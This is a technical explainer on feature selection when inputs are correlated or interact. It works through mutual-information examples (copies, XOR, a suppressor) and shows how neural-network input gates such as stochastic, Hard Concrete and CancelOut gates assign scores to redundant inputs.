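# Feature selection with correlated inputs: why per-feature importance scores can mislead and how interactions are handled

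## What a feature's score can mean when inputs are correlated

Feature selection means choosing which inputs a predictive model should use. The inputs are also called features or variables, and the quantity to predict is the target. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give three reasons for selecting inputs: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. One of their examples is gene expression, where a study may have 6,000 to 60,000 measurements for each patient and fewer than 100 patients.

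Selection methods fall into three families. Filters score the inputs before training, for instance by their correlation with the target. Wrappers treat the learning algorithm as a black box, train it on many subsets of the inputs and keep the subset that predicts best. Embedded methods select inputs during training. Decision trees are embedded methods because they split on some inputs and ignore others. Neural networks are also embedded methods if they multiply each input by a learned number, called a gate, and push some gates towards zero.

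People usually want one score per input, whichever family of methods they use, because comparing every subset is impractical. Ten inputs have about a thousand subsets and a hundred inputs have about 10³⁰, but a hundred inputs have only a hundred scores, which are easy to compute and sort. A laboratory that can afford to follow up twenty genes can take the top twenty from the sorted list.

A single importance score per input makes sense when each input contributes to the prediction separately. Correlation and interaction, which are easy to confuse, both make such a score less meaningful. Inputs are correlated when they are statistically dependent on one another, whatever their relation to the target. Inputs interact when the effect of one on the target depends on the value of another. Either can occur without the other, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

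### Information and relevance

Mutual information measures how much knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an input X and a target Y,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ ( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The fraction compares how often a pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if X and Y were independent. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Unlike the ordinary correlation coefficient, it also registers dependence that does not follow a straight line.

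Conditional mutual information has the same form, with a third variable Z held fixed:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ ( p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) ).

The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Z) is the information that X adds about Y once Z is known. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021) point out in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* that knowing Z can lower the information X provides about Y, leave it unchanged or raise it. The information that a pair of inputs provides about Y is I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y | X₁), which is what the first provides plus what the second adds to it.

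Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, used conditional probabilities to define two degrees of relevance. Let X₋ᵢ be all the inputs except Xᵢ. An input Xᵢ is strongly relevant if p(Y | Xᵢ, X₋ᵢ) differs from p(Y | X₋ᵢ) for some values that actually occur. Equivalently, I(Xᵢ; Y | X₋ᵢ) > 0, which means that Xᵢ adds information about Y even when all the other inputs are known. An input is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but I(Xᵢ; Y | S) > 0 for some subset S of the other inputs, possibly the empty set. Roughly, this means that it has a substitute among the other inputs. All remaining inputs are irrelevant.

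A set of inputs M is a Markov blanket of the target if the other inputs add no information about the target once M is known, that is, if I(Y; X outside M | M) = 0. The full set of inputs is always a blanket, so the interesting blankets are the minimal ones, from which no input can be removed without losing information. Guyon and Elisseeff also apply the term to single inputs, where a blanket of Xᵢ is a set of other inputs that makes Xᵢ unnecessary. Every blanket of the target contains all the strongly relevant inputs, but different blankets can contain different weakly relevant ones.

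### Copies, XOR and a suppressor

Let X₁ be the toss of a fair coin, written as 0 or 1, let X₂ be an exact copy of it, and let the target Y equal X₁. The pair (X₁, Y) is either (0, 0) or (1, 1), each with probability ½, whereas each would have probability ¼ if X₁ and Y were independent. So I(X₁; Y) = 2 × ½ × log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit, and the same holds for X₂. Knowing X₁ determines Y, so I(X₂; Y | X₁) = 0, and likewise I(X₁; Y | X₂) = 0. Both features are weakly relevant and neither is strongly relevant. Y has two smallest Markov blankets, {X₁} and {X₂}. The individual scores add up to 2 bits, although together the features provide only 1 bit of information about Y.

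Common ways of preparing data produce inputs that are very close to exact copies. Kohavi and John give the example of a programmer who feeds a colour with four possible values to a neural network as four indicators, one per colour. Any one indicator can be worked out from the other three, so none is strongly relevant, however much the colour matters.

The copies are redundant because they carry the same information about the target. Correlated inputs are not always redundant. In one of Guyon and Elisseeff's examples, two classes of points are centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and each input has its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The inputs have a correlation of 0.5 across the two classes combined. A classifier that uses only one input is right 84% of the time, and one that averages the two is right 92% of the time, because averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √2.

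The standard example of interaction without correlation is XOR (exclusive or). Let X₁ and X₂ be two independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. All four pairs of values of X₁ and Y occur with probability ¼, so X₁ and Y are independent and I(X₁; Y) = 0 bits. The same is true of X₂. But once X₂ is known, X₁ determines Y, so I(X₁; Y | X₂) = 1 bit, and the pair carries 1 bit about Y. Both inputs are strongly relevant, and the only Markov blanket is the pair. A filter that scores inputs one at a time discards both, and correcting for correlation does not help because the inputs are uncorrelated.

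Kohavi and John combined the two situations in a problem with five binary inputs. The target is the XOR of X₁ and X₂, while X₄ is the negation of X₂ and X₅ the negation of X₃. Each input alone carries 0 bits of information about the target, yet X₁ is strongly relevant because no other input can replace it, X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant because either can replace the other, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant.

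The last example is a suppressor variable, an input that has no relation to the target but helps a model remove noise from another input. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) illustrates this with photographs, where patches of background may reveal the general lighting, which a model can use to correct the brightness of the object it has to recognise. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler example with two inputs. The target y is −1 or 1, and the inputs are x₁ = y + η and x₂ = η, where η is noise. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers y exactly.

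Suppose η is also −1 or 1 with equal probability. Then x₁ is −2 or 2 half the time, which determines the target, and 0 the other half, when both target values are equally likely. So X₁ alone carries ½ bit of information about the target and allows 75% accuracy, while X₂ alone carries 0 bits and allows 50%. Together they carry 1 bit and allow 100%, so X₂ adds ½ bit to X₁. The three examples compare as follows, in bits of information about the target.

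| Example | Correlation of X₁ and X₂ | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | X₁ given X₂ | X₂ given X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suppressor | 0.71 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The suppressor example shows that correlated inputs need not be redundant. Its two inputs have a correlation of 0.71, but the information they give about the target does not overlap. They also do not interact in the sense defined above, because the rule is x₁ − x₂ and a unit of x₁ changes the result by the same amount whatever the value of x₂. The second input is useful only because it is correlated with the noise in the first.

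Wilming and colleagues propose that an input can be important only if it has a statistical association with the target, which would rule out a suppressor. They show that a model's own weights can depart far from this rule. In their example with Gaussian noise, the best linear classifier gives the suppressor a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative input, where c is the correlation of the noise in the two inputs and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the two weights are practically equal in size. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) objects on the same grounds to several popular importance methods, which give suppressors non-zero scores.

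Read literally, however, the rule also disqualifies both XOR bits, because each on its own is independent of the target. Clark and colleagues, who include an XOR problem among their test images, widen the rule to admit inputs that are linked to the target "by construction". This works for artificial data, because the designer knows the construction, but it is little help with real data, where the analyst is still trying to find it out.

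### Redundancy and synergy in one number

It would be convenient to have a single quantity that tells the copies from the XOR bits. Interaction information is the best-known candidate:

I(X₁; Y | X₂) − I(X₁; Y).

It is the change in the information X₁ provides when X₂ becomes known, and it comes out the same if X₁ and X₂ trade places. For the copies it is 0 − 1 = −1 bit, for XOR it is 1 − 0 = +1 bit, and for the suppressor it is 1 − ½ = +½ bit. (Some authors use the opposite sign, so it pays to check the convention before reading anything into a plus or a minus.)

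Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, explain what the quantity actually measures. They split the information in two inputs into four parts: what only X₁ provides, what only X₂ provides, what both provide redundantly, and what only the combination provides, which they call synergy. The information in X₁ alone is then its unique part plus the redundant part. The information in X₁ given X₂ is its unique part plus the synergy. Subtract, and the unique part drops out:

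interaction information = synergy − redundancy.

Redundancy and synergy therefore change the interaction information in opposite directions and can cancel. This happens when the first two examples are combined so that each input has two bits. The first bit is the same in both inputs, and the target includes a copy of it. The second bits are independent coin tosses, and the target also includes their XOR. X₁ alone provides 1 bit about the target, the copied one. Given X₂, it again provides 1 bit, the XOR. The interaction information is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for two inputs that contribute separately, even though neither input here has any unique information. Williams and Beer give a smaller example in which half a bit of redundancy cancels half a bit of synergy.

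The problem is worse with three inputs, because complete redundancy and complete synergy receive the same value. The definition then takes the interaction information of two inputs given the third and subtracts the same quantity without the third. Three copies of the target give 0 − (−1) = +1 bit, and three independent bits whose XOR is the target also give 1 − 0 = +1 bit.

Ordinary information measures cannot separate these four parts, however they are combined. As Wollstadt and colleagues note, they provide only three independent quantities, so any decomposition needs an extra definition of what counts as unique or shared. Each of the two obvious scores for ranking inputs is therefore a mixture. Mutual information is the sum of unique and redundant information. Conditional mutual information leaves out the redundancy, which is often useful when building a small set, but it includes the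 synergy. An input can therefore have high conditional mutual information either because it carries plenty of information of its own or because it is informative in combination with another input, even if it is useless alone.

### The questions behind a score

Which of these scores to use depends on what the analyst wants to know. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) imagine a doctor who has measured several biomarkers and knows who has a disease. The doctor may ask which biomarkers are associated with the disease, whether a particular one must be measured for the best possible prediction, or whether some chosen group of others could replace it. They argue that no importance score can give insight into more than one of these types of association at once. In their example, a model of daily bicycle rentals with 12 inputs,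 scores from shuffling an input's values and scores from retraining without the input ranked the leading inputs differently.

Four questions come up again and again, and the two exact copies are a good test of whether they differ.

Whether a trained model uses an input is a question about that particular function, and when x₁ and x₂ are copies of each other, the data do not settle it. The functions f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ make identical predictions on every example in which x₁ equals x₂. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) works through the averaging function. It depends on both inputs, because moving x₁ from 0 to 2 with x₂ fixed at 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, even though x₁ = 2 with x₂ = 0 never occurs in the data. Whether a model uses one copy or both therefore depends on the training procedure and its random starting point. Readers easily mistake an answer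 about the model for one about the world. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the example of a brain region that a method marks as important for predicting a neurological disease, and that people then discuss as a correlate or even a cause of the disease.

A score can mean how much accuracy would fall without the input. The direct test is retrain-based ablation, which removes the input, trains the model again from scratch and measures the loss of accuracy. Raskutti and colleagues write the ideal version as R*₋ⱼ − R*, the lowest error a class of models can reach without input j minus the lowest it can reach with it. Removing either copy alone doesn't lower accuracy, because the model can use the other. Removing both lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, a drop that no test of one input at a time would reveal.

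The result of an ablation also depends on the type of model used. Suppose X₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, and both X₂ and the target equal X₁². X₂ adds no information beyond X₁, but removing it raises a linear model's squared error from 0 to about 0.09, because the best linear model on X₁ alone always predicts the average. A flexible network could learn to compute the square from X₁, so removing X₂ would barely increase its error. Measuring the loss by accuracy can also hide information that an input carries. If the target is 1 with probability 0.9 when an input is on and 0.7 when it is off, the best guess is 1 in both cases, so removing the input doesn't reduce accuracy.

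When X₁ and X₂ are copies of each other, only one belongs in the smallest sufficient set, and nothing in the data indicates which. A method that selects {X₁} is correct, but its choice is arbitrary, and a second run that selects {X₂} does not contradict it. Which set is sufficient also depends on the model. Kohavi and John give a separate example in which the target is 1 when X₃ is 1 or when X₁ and X₂ are both 1. All three inputs are relevant, but a learner that can only express single "and" rules does best with X₃ alone, at 87.5% accuracy, and adding either of the others lowers its accuracy.

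Is it informative at all? Both copies are, with the full 1 bit each.

So depending on the question, the correct list of important inputs is both copies, neither, exactly one, or whichever the trained model happens to use. For the XOR bits, by contrast, neither is informative by itself, but a model that solves the problem uses both, removing either one drops accuracy to 50%, and both belong in the smallest sufficient set.

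## How learned gates produce a score for each input

A neural network can learn which inputs to use while it learns to predict from them. Each of the D inputs has a gate, a number z between 0 and 1, and the network receives the products z₁x₁, z₂x₂ and so on instead of the inputs. A gate of 1 leaves its input unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it. All examples share the same gates, so a gate describes an input's role in the whole dataset, not in a single example.

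Gradient descent trains the gates and the network's weights together. At each step it works out how the cost would change if each number moved slightly, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the cost. The cost has the form

prediction error + λ × charge for open gates.

Without the charge few gates would close, because an extra input rarely increases the error on the training data.

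Gradient descent can't use the number of open gates as a penalty. The count stays the same as a gate shrinks, then drops suddenly when the gate reaches 0, so there is no slope to follow. Linear models often use the lasso instead, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights. That sum has a slope, but penalizing it also shrinks the weights of useful inputs. In *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates*, Yamada and colleagues (2020) point out that in neural networks, gradient descent with the lasso also leaves small non-zero weights, which the analyst has to cut off at some threshold afterwards.

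### The price of an open gate

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, got round the problem by making the gates random. They wanted to remove superfluous weights and neurons from a network, but the same idea works for inputs. Suppose gate d is open with probability π_d and closed otherwise, independently of the other gates. The average number of open gates is then the sum of the probabilities, which changes smoothly, and the cost becomes

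average error + λ (π₁ + … + π_D).

The slope of this cost with respect to π_d is

(average error with gate d open) − (average error with gate d closed) + λ.

Opening a gate therefore lowers the objective if, on average, it reduces the error by more than λ, the penalty for each input used. An input that reduces the squared error by 0.09 is worth including at λ = 0.05 but not at λ = 0.1. The average is over the random states of all the other gates, so the value of an input depends on which other inputs are likely to be present.

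Computing these averages exactly would mean running the network on all 2^D patterns of open and closed gates. Estimating them from a few random patterns takes little computation, but the estimates are very noisy. Yamada and colleagues warn that even the sign of the estimated slope can be wrong. Practical methods therefore replace the coin toss with a random number that varies continuously, so that each draw can also be used to calculate how a slightly larger or smaller gate would have changed the error.

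### Stochastic gates

The gate that Yamada and colleagues propose is a normally distributed random number, clipped to lie between 0 and 1:

z_d = max(0, min(1, μ_d + ε_d)).

Here μ_d is the number that training adjusts, and ε_d is fresh noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noise level σ is fixed at 0.5, and every μ_d starts at 0.5. With these starting values, a gate is fully closed in 16% of draws, fully open in 16%, and partly open in the remaining 68%.

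A gate counts as open when z_d > 0, which happens with probability Φ(μ_d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The full cost is

average error + λ Σ Φ(μ_d/σ).

The gradient for μ_d is the sum of an error part and a penalty part. The noise doesn't depend on μ_d, so when μ_d rises slightly, z_d rises by the same amount unless it has been clipped. The error part is the slope of the error with respect to z_d, averaged over the noise draws, with clipped draws counted as zero. The penalty part is λ times the height of a bell curve, exp(−μ_d²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)). It always pushes μ_d down, but hardly at all when μ_d is far from zero.

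| μ | Probability that the gate is open | Share of draws with an error gradient | Downward push of the penalty | Fixed gate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.48 λ | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.80 λ | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.48 λ | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 λ | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.999 | 0.16 | 0.01 λ | 1 |

The table also helps explain the choice of σ. An irrelevant input has an error slope near zero, so only the penalty can close its gate, and the penalty has to be strong at the start. With μ = 0.5, the penalty's downward push is largest when σ = 0.5.

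The whole procedure fits into a short list.

1. Set every μ_d to 0.5, give the network's weights random starting values and choose λ.
2. Take a batch of training examples. For each input, draw ε_d from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and compute z_d.
3. Multiply the inputs of every example in the batch by these gates, run the network and average the error. For a steadier estimate, repeat with several sets of draws and average again.
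4. Add λ times the sum of Φ(μ_d/0.5) over all inputs.
5. Compute the gradient of the total, and move the weights and every μ_d a small step downhill.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the gates settle, or until the error on held-out data stops falling.
7. Set each gate permanently to max(0, min(1, μ_d)) and discard the inputs whose gate is 0.

The analyst usually trains the model with several values of λ and keeps the one that gives the best results on held-out data. Yamada and colleagues' code divides the penalty by the number of inputs, D, so the penalty for one input is λ/D rather than λ.

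The noise also lets training reopen a gate that it closed by mistake. Without noise, a gate with negative μ_d is exactly 0 and its error gradient is also 0, so it can never reopen. With noise, a gate at μ_d = −0.2 still opens in about a third of draws, and each of these draws shows whether the input would now be useful. Yamada and colleagues demonstrate this in a linear regression with 60 examples. The gate of an informative input closed early in training and reopened after about 4,000 passes through the data, but in a version without noise it never reopened.

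After training, the fixed gate and the probability Φ(μ_d/σ) are both natural choices for the gate score. The probability gives a finer ranking, because the fixed gate is 0 for every μ_d below 0 and 1 for every μ_d above 1. The two can also give different impressions of the same input. At μ_d = 0, the gate is open in half of the training draws and has an average value of about 0.2, but the fixed gate is 0.

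Yamada and colleagues found that the fixed gates ended up at 0 or 1 on all their synthetic datasets. The score then divides the inputs into two groups but cannot rank them within a group. When the signal is weak, training until the gates reach 0 or 1 can overfit the network, so they suggest stopping early and applying a cutoff such as 0.5 to the gates. Stopping early leaves some gates at intermediate values, but a value such as 0.7 then depends partly on when training stopped.

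*GRAFT* (Ashhad, Hoehndorf and Henao, 2026) applies these gates unchanged to the inputs of a model that predicts how long patients survive. The gated inputs feed both a linear formula and a small neural network, so closing a gate removes the input from both. *GRAFT* uses the same penalty, with λ = 0.01, and draws one set of gates for all the patients in a batch so that the gates describe the patient population rather than individual patients.

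### Sigmoid gates

CancelOut is a simpler gate without noise. Each input has a trainable number w, and its gate value, sigmoid(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), is also its reported score. *MAFS* (Sun, Meng and Wen, 2026) gives the training loss as prediction error − λ₁ Var(w/n) + λ₂ Σ|w/n|, where n is the number of inputs. The variance term lowers the loss when the gates differ more from one another.

The absolute-value term looks like the lasso penalty, but it doesn't penalize gates according to how open they are. A gate with w = 2 is nearly open, at 0.88, and a gate with w = −2 is nearly closed, at 0.12, yet both get the same penalty. The penalty is smallest at w = 0, where the gate is 0.5. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) noticed this in *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* and replaced the absolute values with the plain sum of the w's, so that closing a gate always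 lowers the penalty.

The implementations also differ in their starting values and penalties. In the code that the GitHub user unnir published as *CancelOut*, one version starts every w at 4, which gives a gate of 0.98, and leaves any penalty to the user. The other starts every w at 1, which gives a gate of 0.73, and penalises both the absolute values and the overall length of the vector of w's. A score of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without the code. With the absolute-value penalty, the gate of a useless input tends to settle at 0.5, while with the plain sum it would keep falling towards 0.

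A sigmoid gate never reaches 0, so the analyst must decide how many inputs to keep. In *Development of a differential treatment selection model for depression*, researchers trained a network with a CancelOut layer to predict remission, then trained a separate network on only the highest-scoring inputs. They limited the inputs because patients and clinicians have to supply each one. An automatic search over the model's settings determined how many to keep.

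Other methods change the penalty. EAR-FS, which Sun and colleagues compare with their own MAFS, also uses sigmoid gates but adds λ/Σ(z_d − 0.5)² to the error. This penalty is large when the gates are close to 0.5, so it pushes them away from that value, but it is the same whether all the gates are open or all are closed. MAFS multiplies the inputs by learned weights and penalizes each weight at its own rate, based on a filter's score for that input. It uses these weights only to shortlist inputs, and decision trees produce the final ranking. *SAND* (2025) combines trainable input gains with noise, so that an input with a small gain is too noisy for the rest of the network to use. After training, it keeps the k largest gains and sets the others to 0.

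### Concrete and Hard Concrete gates

A Concrete gate is a smooth imitation of a coin toss. To draw one, take a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β).

Training adjusts log α, which makes the gate more or less likely to be open. The lower the temperature β, the closer s tends to be to 0 or 1. As β approaches 0, s is close to 1 with probability sigmoid(log α) and is otherwise almost always close to 0. At any positive temperature, however, s is never exactly 0, so a closed gate still lets a little of its input through.

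The Hard Concrete gate of Louizos and colleagues fixes this by stretching s slightly beyond both ends of its range and clipping it:

z = max(0, min(1, s(ζ − γ) + γ)), with γ < 0 and ζ > 1.

In their illustration, γ is −0.1, ζ is 1.1 and β is 0.5. With log α = 0, the gate is exactly 0 in 23% of draws and exactly 1 in another 23%. The probability that a gate is open is sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ)), and the penalty is the sum of these probabilities. After training, sigmoid(log α) replaces s in the expression for z, which gives the fixed gate. With these settings, an input drops out when sigmoid(log α) is below about 0.08.

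Yamada and colleagues chose normal noise because the noise in a Hard Concrete gate produces extreme values more often, which makes training less stable. They trained identical networks with each type of noise to tell handwritten 3s from 8s using about six pixels, and repeated the training from 20 random starting points. The number of selected pixels varied more between runs with Hard Concrete gates (a variance of 3.8, compared with 1 for normal noise), and so did the choice of pixels. Average accuracy was similar, at 91.7% and 92.4%, so different sets of pixels supported almost equally good predictions.

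*AutoNFS* (Wydmański and Śmieja, 2025) uses a gate closely related to the Concrete gate. A small network produces a number w_d for each input, and the gate is sigmoid((w_d + noise)/τ). The temperature τ starts at 2 and typically falls by 0.3% after each pass through the data, reaching about 0.1 after a thousand passes, so the gates become almost binary. After training, an input is selected if sigmoid(w_d) exceeds 0.5, and the inputs can also be ranked by w_d.

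The penalty in AutoNFS is λ times the average gate, and Wydmański and Śmieja find that λ = 1 works well across their datasets. At that setting, each fully open gate adds 1/D to the penalty, where D is the number of inputs. This is 0.1 for a dataset with 10 inputs and 0.001 for one with 1,000, so adding columns of pure noise lowers the penalty for keeping each original input.

### Selector layers and LassoNet

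In the Concrete Autoencoder, the user decides in advance how many inputs to keep. Abid, Balin and Zou (2019), in *Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction*, place k selector nodes in front of the network, and each node has a positive number α_j for every input. During training, a node outputs a weighted average of all the inputs, with random weights

m_j = exp((log α_j + g_j)/T) / Σᵢ exp((log αᵢ + gᵢ)/T),

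where the g's are independent noise from a Gumbel distribution. At a high temperature T, the node mixes many inputs. As T falls, one weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0, until the node passes on a single input. Abid and colleagues lower T exponentially from 10 to 0.01. When they kept it high throughout, the nodes never settled on single inputs, and when they kept it low, the nodes settled at once on poor ones.

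After training, each node selects the input with its largest α_j, so the method produces a list of k inputs rather than a score for every input. The list can contain repeats because the formula allows two nodes to choose the same input. In its main form, the method selects inputs from which a network can reconstruct all the others. It doesn't use a target, so an input that is excellent for reconstruction can still be useless for predicting a disease.

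LassoNet has no gates in the usual sense. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, add a linear shortcut to an ordinary network, so that the prediction is θ₁x₁ + … + θ_Dx_D plus the network's output. The cost is the error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the θ's, subject to the constraint

|W_jk| ≤ M |θ_j| for every unit k in the first hidden layer,

where W_jk is the weight from input j to unit k. If θ_j is 0, all the first-layer weights of input j must also be 0, and the input disappears from the whole model. If θ_j is 0.02 and M has its default value of 10, none of these weights can exceed 0.2. Setting M to 0 gives the ordinary lasso, and a very large M removes the constraint. An input whose effect is entirely non-linear therefore still needs a non-zero linear weight, and has to pay for it.

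Training starts with all the inputs and a small λ, then raises λ in steps until no inputs remain. After each gradient step, a correction shrinks the θ's and restores the constraint, which produces exact zeros. The LassoNet software scores each input by the value of λ at which it drops out. Unlike a gate value, this score comes from a series of models with fewer and fewer inputs.

| Method | What it reports for each input | What determines how many inputs remain |
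|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gates | max(0, min(1, μ)) | λ |
| Hard Concrete gates | Stretched and clipped sigmoid(log α) | λ |
| CancelOut | sigmoid(w), never exactly 0 | A cutoff chosen by the analyst |
| AutoNFS | Selected or not, or w for a ranking | λ |
| Concrete Autoencoder | Selected or not | The number of nodes, k |
| LassoNet | The λ at which the input drops out | λ |

### The case for independent gates

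The noise for each stochastic gate is drawn independently, so one opening probability per input is enough to describe the gates' joint distribution. Independent gates cannot implement a rule such as "open exactly one of these two" when each is open half the time, because both will be open in a quarter of the draws and neither in another quarter.

Yamada and colleagues justify the restriction with a proposition about mutual information. It compares two problems. In the first, the analyst chooses a set S of exactly k inputs to maximise I(X_S; Y), the information that these inputs provide about the target. In the second, the analyst chooses a probability πᵢ between 0 and 1 for each input to maximise the information that the randomly gated inputs provide about the target. The gates are independent, and the average number of open gates, Σπᵢ, may not exceed k. The proposition states that the two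 problems are equivalent under two assumptions:

1. There is a set S* of k inputs such that I(Xᵢ; Y | X₋ᵢ) > 0 for every input i in S*.
2. I(X outside S*; Y | X in S*) = 0.

The first assumption is that every input in S* is strongly relevant, and the second is that S* is a Markov blanket of the target. Together they require S* to be exactly the set of strongly relevant inputs and k to be the size of that set.

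The proof first drops the requirement that gates open independently and allows any probability distribution over sets of open gates. The information from the gated inputs is then an average of I(X_S; Y) over these sets. A set that lacks some input i from S* provides at most I(X; Y) − I(Xᵢ; Y | X₋ᵢ), which is less than the full information I(X; Y) by the first assumption. A set that contains all of S* provides the full information by the second assumption. The best distribution therefore uses only sets that contain S*. These sets have at least k members, and their average size may not exceed k, so the distribution must always choose S* itself. Independent gates can also do this, with πᵢ = 1 for the inputs in S* and 0 for the rest, so requiring independence doesn't lower the maximum information.

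One step of the proof is not quite exact. It writes the information as an average, which assumes that an observer can tell which gates are open. But if an input is 0 or 1, an observed 0 may come from the data or from a closed gate. The conclusion still holds, because the average can only overstate the information and is exact when the gates are fixed.

The result supports using gates to select inputs, but it offers little evidence that gate scores can rank them, because at the optimum every gate is 0 or 1 regardless of how much information its input adds. The proposition also describes the best possible gates, which gradient descent may not find.

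Yamada and colleagues call the assumptions "quite benign". They hold, for example, if the inputs are jointly normal, no input is an exact linear combination of the others, and the target is a non-degenerate function of some of the inputs plus independent noise. They also hold for the two XOR bits.

With correlated inputs, however, they can hold by a very small margin. Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and the target is their sum plus noise. Both are strongly relevant, but dropping one raises the lowest possible squared error by only 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02. Under the proposition's limit of two inputs, the best solution keeps both. Actual training instead adds a penalty for each input kept, and if that penalty is above 0.02, keeping one input gives a lower total loss than keeping both.

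When a needed input has a perfect substitute, no set satisfies both assumptions, so the proposition does not apply. This happens with the two exact copies and with Kohavi and John's five binary inputs, where X₄ can replace X₂.

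## How gates divide credit among correlated inputs

Exact copies are the simplest correlated inputs, and a short calculation shows how their gates behave. Suppose x₁, x₂ and the target all equal the result of the same coin toss, written as −1 or 1. With the network's weights fixed at 1, the prediction is z₁x₁ + z₂x₂. Gate 1 is open with probability p and gate 2 with probability q, independently of each other.

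With exactly one gate open, the prediction is correct. With both open it is twice the target, and with neither open it is 0, so the squared error is 1 in either case. The expected loss is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 2pq.

| p | q | Neither open | Exactly one open | Both open | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
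| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The point p = q = 0.5 is a saddle point, with the lowest loss among pairs where p = q and the highest among pairs where p + q = 1. The slope there is zero, so two perfectly balanced gates would stay there, but the random draws in training soon open a small gap between p and q, which then grows. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies p − q by 1.2, so probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495 reach 1 and 0 after 26 steps. Two identical inputs therefore end with scores of 1 and 0, and which input gets the 1 is random.

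The penalty for open gates has no part in this, since λ(p + q) is the same for every pair that adds up to 1. The cause is the noise in the gates, as a rearrangement of the loss makes clear:

(1 − p − q)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

The squared term is the error of the average prediction, which is 0 whenever p + q = 1. The other two terms are the variances of the gates, which are 0 only if each gate is always open or always closed. The clipped normal gates of Yamada and colleagues behave the same way. Their expected loss is 0.26 when μ = 0.5 for both copies, and 0.03 when μ = 1.5 for one copy and −0.5 for the other.

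Sigmoid gates such as CancelOut's have no noise, so their loss is just (1 − z₁ − z₂)². Any split that adds up to 1 has zero loss, and the starting values determine which split the gates reach. For example, equal starting values give 0.5 each.

When training adjusts the weights as well as the gates, both gates can also stay open with a weight of ½ on each input. This also gives zero error, but the penalty is 2λ instead of λ. Training can get stuck there if λ is below ¼, because closing one gate while the other input still has a weight of ½ raises the squared error by ¼ and lowers the penalty by only λ. So the same two inputs can get scores of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1.

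### Opening exactly one gate

A joint rule for the two gates avoids the problem. One coin toss decides which gate opens, gate 1 on heads and gate 2 on tails. Each gate is open half the time, so the scores are equal, and the loss is always 0 because exactly one gate is open in every draw. Independent gates cannot follow this rule.

More generally, if r is the probability that both gates are open, the loss is 1 − p − q + 2r. When the gates never open together, r is 0, and the loss is 0 for any p and q that add up to 1. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 then give the same loss as 0.5 and 0.5. Drawing the gates jointly, as some methods do, therefore makes an equal split possible but doesn't guarantee it.

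Yamada and colleagues' proposition that independent gates lose no information does not apply to copies, because neither copy is strongly relevant. When credit is split equally between two copies, the coin-toss rule provides the full 1 bit of information about the target. Independent gates with the same probabilities provide only 0.75 bits, because both gates are closed in a quarter of the draws.

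### Near-copies

Real inputs are rarely exact copies. Suppose the target equals x₁, while x₂ is only a close relative, with the same variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ with x₁. Only x₁ is needed, since x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is known. If gate 2 alone is open, the squared error is 2(1 − ρ), and the expected loss becomes

1 − p − q + 2pq + 2(1 − ρ)q(1 − p).

The best solution is now p = 1 and q = 0, but training can still settle on p = 0 and q = 1 whenever the correlation ρ is above 0.5. Raising p slightly from there would mostly add draws in which both gates are open, which have a larger error. When both probabilities start near 0.5, gate 2 ends up open if q exceeds p by more than (1 − ρ)/ρ.

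| Correlation ρ | Squared error with x₂ alone | Lead at which gate 2 ends up open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.43 |

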